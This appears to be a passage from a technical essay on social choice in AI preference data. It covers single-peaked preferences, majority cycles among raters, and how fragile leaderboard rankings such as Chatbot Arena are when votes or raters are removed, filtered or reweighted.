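The guarantees for single-peaked preferences help a developer only if the raters share an axis. If all raters want as much quality as possible and perceive it alike, they submit the same ranking, and the best output wins under any sensible rule, whoever joins or leaves. Being able to picture outputs on a "quality axis" from worst to best therefore doesn't show that the guarantees are useful.

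Single-peakedness matters when raters want different amounts of something, such as length, formality or caution. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, gives a political example with three outputs: a party is fascist, it is not fascist, or its agenda is too complicated for either label. One rater ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and another "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Both rankings are single-peaked on an axis with "complicated" in the middle. But a third rater who hates evasive answers would put "complicated" last, and no axis would make all three rankings single-peaked.

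### Errors about quality

Raters may also want the same thing but misjudge which output has more of it. A standard way to describe this is the Mallows model, one of several that *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) covers. The model starts from one central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more pairs they reverse. Suppose the central ranking is the correct one, ABC, and each reversed pair halves a ranking's probability. A rater then puts A last with probability 1/7, B with 2/7 and C with 4/7.

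Rankings of three outputs fit an axis only if at least one output is never ranked last. In a pool of fifteen such raters, each output gets at least one last place about 89% of the time, so usually no axis fits. Lackner and Lackner (2015), in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, prove that single-peaked pools become likely under this model when errors are rare enough. Even then, the axis can arise by chance. With three outputs, it may put A in the middle just because nobody happened to rank A last.

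The lack of an axis that makes preferences single-peaked matters little here, because raters' errors are independent and tend to cancel out. Each rater puts A above B with probability 2/3, so a majority wrongly puts B above A about 9% of the time with 15 raters and well under 0.1% of the time with 101.

Errors that raters share don't cancel out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that stressful working conditions could push many raters' judgments in the same direction. They have a plan for testing this but no data yet.

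### How few rankings fit an axis

If a rater's preferences are single-peaked on a given axis, the rater must rank one of the two end outputs last. If we remove that output, the next-to-last place must go to one of the two new ends, and so on up to first place, where only one output remains. That makes two choices for every place except the first, so $2^{m-1}$ of the $m!$ possible rankings of $m$ outputs are single-peaked on that axis.

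| Outputs | Possible rankings | Rankings that fit a given axis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 13% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 64 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 | 0.014% |

All the raters' rankings also have to be single-peaked on the same axis. If fifteen raters rank three outputs at random, the chance that some axis fits them all is about 0.7%. With only three raters it is 78%, so a good fit in a pool that small is weak evidence that preferences are single-peaked.

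Real raters don't answer at random, but exact fits to a shared axis seem to be rare among voters too. According to *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?* (2015), real elections are "almost never single-peaked". Several studies cited in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) suggest that majority cycles may nevertheless be rare in real elections. These findings are compatible because a shared axis rules out cycles, but many pools that lack a shared axis have no cycles either.

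### Adding a second axis

Suppose raters care about both length and caution, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Output A is short and direct, at (2, 2). B is long and direct, at (8, 2), and C is medium-length and very cautious, at (5, 8). Each rater has an ideal combination and ranks the outputs by how close they are to it.

| Rater | Ideal length and caution | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Ranking |
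|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.1 | ABC |
| 2 | (8, 4) | 6.3 | 2.0 | 5.0 | BCA |
| 3 | (4, 7) | 5.4 | 6.4 | 1.4 | CAB |

Among three raters, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. There is no Condorcet winner, even though each rater is perfectly consistent and has a single favourite point.

Finding two or three axes that fit raters' preferences guarantees much less than finding one, because conditions with more than one axis can be very weak. Under one definition that Elkind and colleagues examine, every profile with up to four outputs counts as single-peaked in two dimensions, and every profile with up to sixteen outputs does in three.

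Agreement about quality can also prevent preferences from being single-peaked. Suppose output D is the only correct answer, and A, B and C are wrong answers of increasing length. A rater who likes short answers ranks them DABC, and one who likes long answers ranks them DCBA. Each rater's last choice must be at an end of the axis, so A and C are the two ends. Single-peakedness would also require D to be next to both A and C, which is impossible because B is between them too.

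This failure is harmless, since everyone puts D first. More generally, suppose raters agree on each output's quality $q_x$ and differ only in the length $t$ they want. If a rater values an output of length $\ell_x$ at $q_x-(\ell_x-t)^2$, her preference for $x$ over $y$ depends on the sign of

$$q_x-q_y-\ell_x^2+\ell_y^2+2t(\ell_x-\ell_y).$$

This is a straight line in $t$, so its sign changes at most once as $t$ increases. The preferences are therefore single-crossing, which gives the same protection as single-peakedness under rules that pick a weak Condorcet winner. The result assumes that all raters make the same trade-off between quality and length.

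### Testing a dataset

A developer with full rankings can use an algorithm described by Elkind and colleagues to find an axis, or show that none exists, in time proportional to the size of the data. A quick first check is to count the outputs that at least one rater ranks last. If there are more than two, the pool is not single-peaked.

Lackner and Lackner also give a test that doesn't mention an axis, which they credit to Ballester and Haeringer. A profile is single-peaked exactly when it contains neither of two patterns:

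- Among some three outputs, each is the lowest of the three for at least one rater.
- Two raters put some three outputs in opposite orders, but both prefer a fourth output to the middle one of the three.

The two raters who put D first show the second pattern.

An exact test for single-peakedness will almost always fail in a large pool because some raters make mistakes. If 5% of raters wrongly put the middle of three outputs last, a pool of fifteen fits the true axis 46% of the time, but a pool of 100 fits it only 0.6% of the time. A more informative measure is the number of raters that have to be deleted before the rest fit.

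Finding the axis with the fewest misfits is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Counting the misfits on a given axis is much easier, according to *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012). With few outputs, a developer can therefore try every axis. If an axis and its mirror image count as one, there are only 60 axes for five outputs and 2,520 for seven.

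A test is more convincing if the axis is chosen in advance, because searching thousands of axes for the best one will find some apparent structure even in random rankings. For example, a developer could sort the outputs by word count and compare the share of rankings that are single-peaked in that order with the share expected by chance, which is 13% for five outputs.

Another check is to look for cycles, which also works with pairwise comparisons. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) measures the share of all sets of three outputs that form a cycle, which would average 25% if a coin toss decided each pair. A real majority cycle shows that the raters don't share an axis, but raters who don't share one may still produce no cycles.

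With few comparisons, it is also hard to show that there are no cycles. Statistical tests usually assume that there are none and look for evidence against this, so a small dataset passes easily. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead starts by assuming that there are cycles. Its test concludes that majorities are consistent only if the results for every three outputs are far enough from a cycle in either direction.

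By Toyoda's formula, this takes about 105 comparisons per pair at the usual 5% error level if every pair splits 60 to 40, about 420 if they split 55 to 45, and about 2,600 if they split 52 to 48. The test also requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, which leaderboards rarely have.

### How many misfits a winner can survive

A few misfits, raters who don't fit the axis, need not change the Condorcet winner. Suppose $w$ is the Condorcet winner among the raters who do fit. By the margin bound for new arrivals, $w$ is still the Condorcet winner of the whole pool if there are fewer misfits than $w$'s smallest head-to-head margin among the raters who fit.

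Misfits reduce the number of later changes the margin protects against. If 10 misfits join the earlier pool of 101 raters, the original margin protects $w$ against 10 further arrivals or departures instead of 20.

The tolerance can also be very small. Deleting the four ABC voters from the 23-voter cycle in Conitzer and colleagues leaves 19 voters who fit an axis with C in the middle. Among those 19, C beats A by 15 to 4 but beats B by only 10 to 9. The four deleted voters all prefer B to C, so counting them reverses that narrow win and brings back the cycle.

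A developer who has every rater's ranking can skip this step and compute the margins for the whole pool. The bound is more useful when the developer has good reason to think most raters share an axis but knows little about the rest.

### Cycles in human votes

There seems to be no published test of whether human raters' rankings of model outputs are single-peaked. One reason is that most raters only compare pairs, and a single comparison is consistent with any axis. OpenAssistant would be an obvious place to start because its contributors ranked whole sets of replies.

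The closest evidence comes from public votes on Chatbot Arena. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) examines selected AI models in four Chatbot Arena datasets and finds majority cycles for image generation and vision, but none for text or search. In the vision data, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

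Some of these cycles are weak evidence. In the paper's image data, which cover eight models labeled A to H, B beats D with 52% of the votes, D beats C with 52%, and C beats B with 51%. It takes about 10,000 votes on a pair to reduce the standard error to half a percentage point, so a cycle with margins this small could easily be chance. Arena users also write their own prompts, so a cycle in the pooled votes may reflect differences in prompts as well as in tastes.

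The cycles did not affect first place. Gharat and colleagues found a Condorcet winner in all four datasets and in three others they checked. In the image data, model A beat each rival with at least 60% of the votes. If that is typical, cycles may be fairly common among lower-ranked models without affecting which model comes first. This is less reassuring when raters compare several outputs sampled from one model, because there may be no clear leader.

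Other Arena data suggest that a single score per model does not fully capture voters' preferences. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry predicts. They attribute this to voters comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the finding is evidence that preferences have more than one dimension, but not that they form cycles.

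Raters agree often when one model is much better than the other. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) had graduate students check comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. Users and these experts agreed on 72% to 83% of comparisons, and the two experts agreed with each other on 79.4% in one match-up and 89.8% in the other. These figures suggest that raters largely share a view of quality in such cases, but we can't tell from them whether the remaining disagreements come from taste or error.

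Cycles could become more common as raters compare more outputs. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that if raters' rankings are random, the chance of a cycle approaches 100% as the number of outputs grows. Real rankings are far more alike than random ones, so we can't use the theorem to predict how often cycles occur in practice.

### Reward models with ideal points

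Some reward models assume that each rater or group has an ideal response. *PAL* (2024) represents responses as points in a learned space and bases the reward on a response's distance from an ideal point. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that political scientists and psychologists have long used such models to describe people with different preferences. The raters in Hollender and Kraiczy's linear model have no ideal point, because each always prefers responses that lie further in one direction.

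If the learned space had one dimension, every rater's ranking would be single-peaked. But with two or more dimensions, the pooled preferences of raters with ideal points can form cycles, as the length and caution example shows. So the success of an ideal-point model is not evidence for a single shared axis. It would be more useful to fit the model with one dimension and then with several, and compare how well each version predicts new judgments.

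### Unstable labels

Any test for an axis also depends on how stable the rankings are. In the swapped-choice experiment from *Aligning to Illusions* (March 2026), 50 participants chose the better of two AI responses and then justified their choice. In four trials per participant, 200 in total, the justification page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

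This doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, because the page showed only one response and a participant with a real preference could have forgotten which text she had picked. But the participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above chance. Labels this unstable would make many raters look like misfits even if their underlying preferences shared an axis. A developer could ask some raters to rank the same outputs twice to see how many misfits come from inconsistency alone.

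Some raters may not have a single ranking to report. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model people whose priorities can conflict, such as saving the most lives and protecting their own family. Forcing such a person to choose may produce arbitrary or inconsistent answers.

Suppose a rater cares about accuracy, brevity and tone, and ranks three outputs ABC on accuracy, BCA on brevity and CAB on tone. If she always chooses the output that is better on more of these criteria, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Her answers form a cycle, so they can't be single-peaked on any axis. Flanigan and Si suggest letting people say they are undecided, which in their simulations could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn people's preferences.

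Similar caution applies when language models act as raters. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds cycles in models' pairwise choices, but notes that a mixture of several consistent rankings can produce such cycles.

### Whether deliberation creates a shared axis

Some political theorists argue that discussion can lead people to view a question along the same axis, such as more or less caution, even if they still disagree about the answer. The main evidence comes from deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens discusses an issue and answers the same questions before and after. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List and colleagues found that participants came closer to sharing an axis after deliberating, especially on issues that had received little public attention.

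Valeria Ottonelli and Daniele Porello objected in *On the Elusive Notion of Meta-Agreement* (2013) that this kind of agreement is very demanding and leaves little room for pluralism. People have to agree on both which dimension matters and where each option lies along it. Raters who all care about caution might still disagree about which of two answers is more cautious.

Formal work also gives reasons for doubt, although it concerns convergence of opinions, not single-peakedness. *Iterative Deliberation via Metric Aggregation* (Ben Zvi, Leizerovich and Talmon, 2021) makes the very optimistic assumption that deliberation brings people's opinions closer together, yet finds settings in which repeated rounds may fail.

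Discussion can also stop rankings from fitting an axis by drawing attention to something new. If the three raters in the length and caution example thought only about length, their rankings would be CAB, BCA and CAB. These fit an axis, and C would beat both A and B. Once someone points out how cautious C is, the raters weigh caution as well, and their rankings become ABC, BCA and CAB, which produce a cycle.

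Most annotators work alone, so any benefit from deliberation is more relevant to tools like the Habermas Machine. Its developers could test for this benefit by asking participants to rank the same statements before and after discussion, then comparing how many rankings are single-peaked on a common axis each time.

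## What happens when raters or comparisons are removed from real data

On several public leaderboards for AI models, deleting a tiny share of the votes can change the winner. Anyone who has a leaderboard's votes can check this by deleting some and recomputing the ranking. A test for a shared axis is harder to run because it needs full rankings, which few datasets contain.

### Finding the most influential votes

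Huang and colleagues searched for small sets of votes whose removal would change the top model on a Bradley-Terry leaderboard. They couldn't try every set, because each would need a new fit and one of their datasets, with 57,477 votes, has about 1.65 billion possible pairs alone. They used a four-step shortcut instead.

They first fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and note the gap between the leader's score and a rival's, beginning with the closest rival. Next, they estimate how much each vote contributes to that gap. To do this, they give vote $n$ a weight $w_n$, normally 1, and calculate how quickly the fitted scores change as the weight changes:

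$$\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial w_n} = H^{-1} x_n\,(y_n - p_n).$$

Here $x_n$ has a 1 for the first model in the comparison, a −1 for the second and 0 for all others. The result $y_n$ is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and $p_n$ is its predicted chance of winning. The matrix $H$ accounts for how much evidence the other votes provide. Surprising results matter most. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss has nine times the influence of a win. (For Bradley-Terry, the paper prints an extra factor of $p_n(1-p_n)$, which doesn't follow from its own general formula.)

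The third step is to sort the votes by influence and drop those that do most to keep the leader ahead. The last step is to refit the model to the remaining votes and check whether the rival now leads. The influence estimates are approximate, but every change of leader in the table is real because the refit is exact. The search can still miss smaller sets of votes whose removal would change the leader, because several votes may have a large effect together even if none does alone.

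| Dataset | Judges | Votes removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

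In the Chatbot Arena data, which are several years old, removing two votes swaps the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 questions written to tell models apart, is much more stable. Huang and colleagues credit its expert judges and carefully designed questions. MT-bench also compares only six models, so its top two may be farther apart.

### A very small lead

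The top two models on Chatbot Arena were almost level. When Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving the second-placed model, changing the leader required 38 deletions. Removing the second- to fifth-placed models raised the number to 63.

Random deletions affect the rankings far less. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. With 0.1% removed, it stayed first 97% of the time. On every other dataset, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials that removed a random 1%.

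These rates allow a rough estimate of the lead. If votes are independent, deleting a random 1% shifts the gap between two scores by about a tenth of its standard error. A lead that survives such a deletion only 77% of the time is about 0.07 standard errors, so a fresh sample of the same size could have put either model first with almost equal probability. Close contests outside AI are just as fragile, and removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games swaps the top two teams.

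The swap on Chatbot Arena is a failure of winner invariance, but the ranking changed in the expected direction. In both deleted votes, the second-placed GPT-4 version had lost to a much weaker model, and deleting a model's losses should raise its score. In a Bradley-Terry fit, a rater's honest answer can move the ranking away from her own preference. We can't tell from these data whether that happened here, because each vote involved only one of the two GPT-4 versions and we don't know which of them the voter would have preferred.

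The deletions also remove individual votes, whereas removing a rater removes all her votes, including those that help the other side. MT-bench looks the safest in the table, but its 3,355 human votes came from 58 people, or about 58 votes each. Two people with an average number of votes therefore cast about 116, more than the 92 whose removal changes the leader. Their votes wouldn't all favor the same side, so removing both people need not change the leader, but the 2.74% figure makes the pool of raters look larger than it is.

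### Removing inconsistent raters

Quality filters often remove people rather than single votes. Ghafouri and colleagues examined how one such filter affects PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The filter identifies annotators whose ratings vary a lot within one theme, such as self-harm or privacy.

Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator who had rated at least five prompts on a theme, they calculated the variance of those ratings and divided it by the variance expected from the same number of her ratings chosen at random. A ratio well below 1 means she rates prompts on the same theme alike.

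The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio. The consistent half rated prompts as 13 points more harmful than the other half did, which is the shift mentioned earlier. The 18.6% of prompts with a changed majority label come from a simulation of a typical annotation project. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the cutoff for "harmful".

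The filter may have changed fewer labels than the reported 18.6%. The paper's appendix counts 17 prompts whose label changes when only the consistent half votes, and 11 whose label changes when only the inconsistent half does. The 18.6% may include both groups, because their total of 28 is 18.6% of about 150 prompts, whereas 17 would be 18.6% of only about 91. If so, the filter itself changed about 11% of the labels. Halving a pool will also change some labels by chance, and a comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many.

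The filter may also penalise careful annotators. Someone who rates a mild question about self-harm 10 and a dangerous one 90 has a high variance within that theme, while someone who rates every mention of self-harm 90 looks consistent. This could partly explain why the consistent half gave higher ratings.

The filter shifted the average rating in one direction even though it didn't select annotators by how harmful they found the prompts. None of this is a no-show paradox, because removing a rater from a majority vote between two labels can never help the label that rater chose.

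### Who is in the pool

Who is recruited can change a ranking as much as filtering does. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) had people born in 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate their responses. It ranked the models using 1,246 participants, then repeated the ranking with random samples of 100. The smaller samples were so noisy that any of the top ten models could do well. Llama-7B also ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa.

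The researchers also let random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people choose a model for everyone. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population rated lower on average. Groups of 100 white Americans tended to choose models with higher average ratings across the population than representative groups of 100 did, but those choices left non-white participants worse off.

These models are old, but a larger study of newer ones also found differences between groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a leaderboard built from the judgments of 23,404 people in the US and UK. Each participant talked to two of 28 models at once and then compared them. The researchers work for Prolific, the platform that recruited the participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters.

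Age changed the rankings most. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34, but among people aged 55 and over it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. A developer who recruited only young Americans would have picked a different winner, and no counting rule could have corrected for the missing raters.

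Some disagreements between groups of raters could be due to chance, because small groups cast few votes on each pair of models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) divides votes from LMArena and HUMAINE by group and finds that groups can prefer opposite models in the same pair. One ethnic group in its HUMAINE data cast 1,392 votes across 15 models, or about 13 votes per pair. Even if 60% of a group prefers one model, the other wins a majority of 13 votes about 23% of the time.

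### How many raters make a result repeatable

Projects that collect several judgments per item usually stop at three to five, which is rarely enough when preferences are closely split. If 60% of a population prefers output A to output B, a majority of a random group of five will prefer B about 32% of the time. This falls to about 15% for a group of 25 and about 2% for a group of 101.

A developer with a fixed evaluation budget must choose between more items and more raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that using as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison of two AI models more reproducible than spreading the same total number of responses over more items.

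But the same people usually rate many items, and each rater's habits affect all of their ratings. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured what happens when an analysis ignores this. They used real ratings to simulate two models. One answered like the human raters, and the other did the same except that a share of its answers (30% in the main results) changed at random. They then tested whether they could tell the two models apart from the data.

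In the DICES dataset, 123 raters all judged the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, a comparison of the models' accuracy gave a p-value of 0.019 when the simulation drew raters separately for each item, and 0.045 when it kept the same raters across all items. In a dataset of toxic comments that people had rated in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

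The best number of raters per item varied with the dataset and the measure. For accuracy, it was 40 on DICES and one on the toxic comments. Measures that compare the whole spread of answers often needed more raters than measures that use only the most common answer.

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct estimate for leaderboards. More than 1,900 speakers of Indian languages made over 120,000 comparisons of seven text-to-speech systems. About 100 raters were enough to reproduce the full ranking with a rank correlation of at least 0.95 for seven systems, and about 200 were enough for five.

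The correlation itself partly explains why fewer systems need more raters. Swapping the top two systems leaves a correlation of 0.96 when there are seven systems, but only 0.90 when there are five. A seven-system leaderboard can therefore meet the target with the wrong winner. For a developer who cares only about first place, a better measure is how often different samples of raters produce the same winner.

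### Counting no-show paradoxes

None of these studies of AI ratings counts no-show paradoxes. They record whether a ranking or label changes, but not whether the people removed would have preferred the new result. The closest figures come from Xia and from Mohsin and colleagues, who found that failures were rare in the PrefLib rankings.

Most leaderboard data can't settle the question, because a voter who compares a single pair of models seldom judges both the old winner and the new one. PRISM is more promising because its average participant rated 14 of the 21 models. If the missing ratings are random, about 43% of participants rated both models in any given pair. A researcher could run the leave-one-rater-out check on these data and see whether the removed participants who rated both winners scored the new one higher.

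### Setting exclusion rules in advance

If two votes decide first place, a developer who tries several reasonable filters after seeing the results may unintentionally choose the winner. The two deleted Chatbot Arena votes would be easy to remove as mistakes, since the language model GPT-5.1 preferred the GPT-4 answer both times when Huang and colleagues showed it the responses. But a developer who removes such upsets for one model has to remove them for every model, including the other GPT-4 version. Writing down the filtering rule before calculating any scores makes selective cleaning harder.

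Applying the rule before raters vote also helps. On HUMAINE, a language model checked for low-effort messages during each conversation and warned participants who sent them. Petrova and colleagues removed anyone who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample. Because the check came before participants compared the models, it couldn't depend on which model they chose.

Another option is to repeat some questions and remove raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeating items tests reliability better than measuring variation within a theme, because the annotator sees the same item twice.

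A rule chosen in advance can still be bad if it removes a point of view along with careless work. As Coyne argues, filters based on agreement are especially risky when raters are meant to represent a population.

### Reweighting to a target population

When a pool contains too few people from some group, a developer can give their votes more weight. Petrova and colleagues reweight HUMAINE's results to match the US and UK censuses. This corrects for the known mismatch in age, ethnicity and politics, but not for other differences between people who take paid online studies and everyone else.

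Reweighting also makes the result depend more on fewer people. Suppose a pool has 80 younger and 20 older raters, and the developer wants the two groups to count equally. Each older rater then has four times the weight of a younger one, and the pool is about as precise as 64 equally weighted raters. Losing one older rater can shrink a lead four times as much as losing one younger rater.

Less obviously, reweighting can destroy the Borda count's participation guarantee. In a hand-worked example, two older raters rank three outputs ACB. Of four younger raters, three rank them BCA and one ranks them BAC. The developer averages the Borda points within each age group and weights the groups equally. An older rater with the ranking ABC then joins.

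| Average Borda points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger raters | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Older raters before she joins | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Both groups before she joins | 1.125 | 1.000 | 0.875 |
| Older raters after she joins | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Both groups after she joins | 1.125 | 1.167 | 0.708 |

A was winning, but adding a rater whose favourite is A makes it lose to B. The older group's total weight is fixed, so the new rater takes some of it from the two raters already there. They gave A two more points than B, while she gives it only one more, so A's average lead within the group shrinks.

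With two outputs this can't happen, because every rater who prefers A gives it the same lead. A developer can also avoid the problem by fixing the weights of older and younger raters' ballots at the start. Each new ballot then adds to the totals without reducing anyone else's weight, so participation holds again. But the groups' shares will drift from the target as people join, so the developer has to choose between exact shares and guaranteed participation.

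### Intervals and ties

The simulations by Pandita and colleagues support resampling whole raters, but leaderboards often resample individual votes. Anand and colleagues resampled their comparisons 500 times and refitted the Bradley-Terry model each time. If they treated each person's votes as independent, their intervals of two to six points are probably too narrow.

Neither kind of resampling can detect an error that all the raters share, such as the effect of stressful working conditions that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect, because every resample contains the same bias. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

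When intervals overlap, a leaderboard can report a tie. Chatbot Arena gave each model a rank of one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own. Anand and colleagues use a similar rule, under which ElevenLabs v3 and Sonic 3 share second place behind Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS.

Allowing ties usually makes first place more stable. Huang and colleagues repeated their deletions with rankings that allow ties, counting any change in the group of models sharing first place. The number of deletions needed to change that group, compared with the number needed to change the leader without ties, rose from 2 to 29 on Chatbot Arena and from 28 to 125 on Vision Arena. On Search Arena it fell from 61 to 25, because another model joined the top group before any model overtook the leader.

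Checking whether intervals overlap is also a crude way to tell whether two models differ. If two independent scores have equally wide 95% intervals, the intervals separate only when the gap between the scores is about 2.8 times its standard error, although the usual threshold is 1.96. A better test calculates the gap between the two models in every resample of raters and reports an interval for that gap.

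Raters should be able to report ties too. On HUMAINE, only 10% of overall judgments were ties, compared with 65% of judgments on trust, ethics and safety. Forcing an answer there would have produced many votes that reflected little preference. Petrova and colleagues instead used an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that gives ties their own probability. A developer who must deploy one of several tied models can choose the cheapest or fastest.
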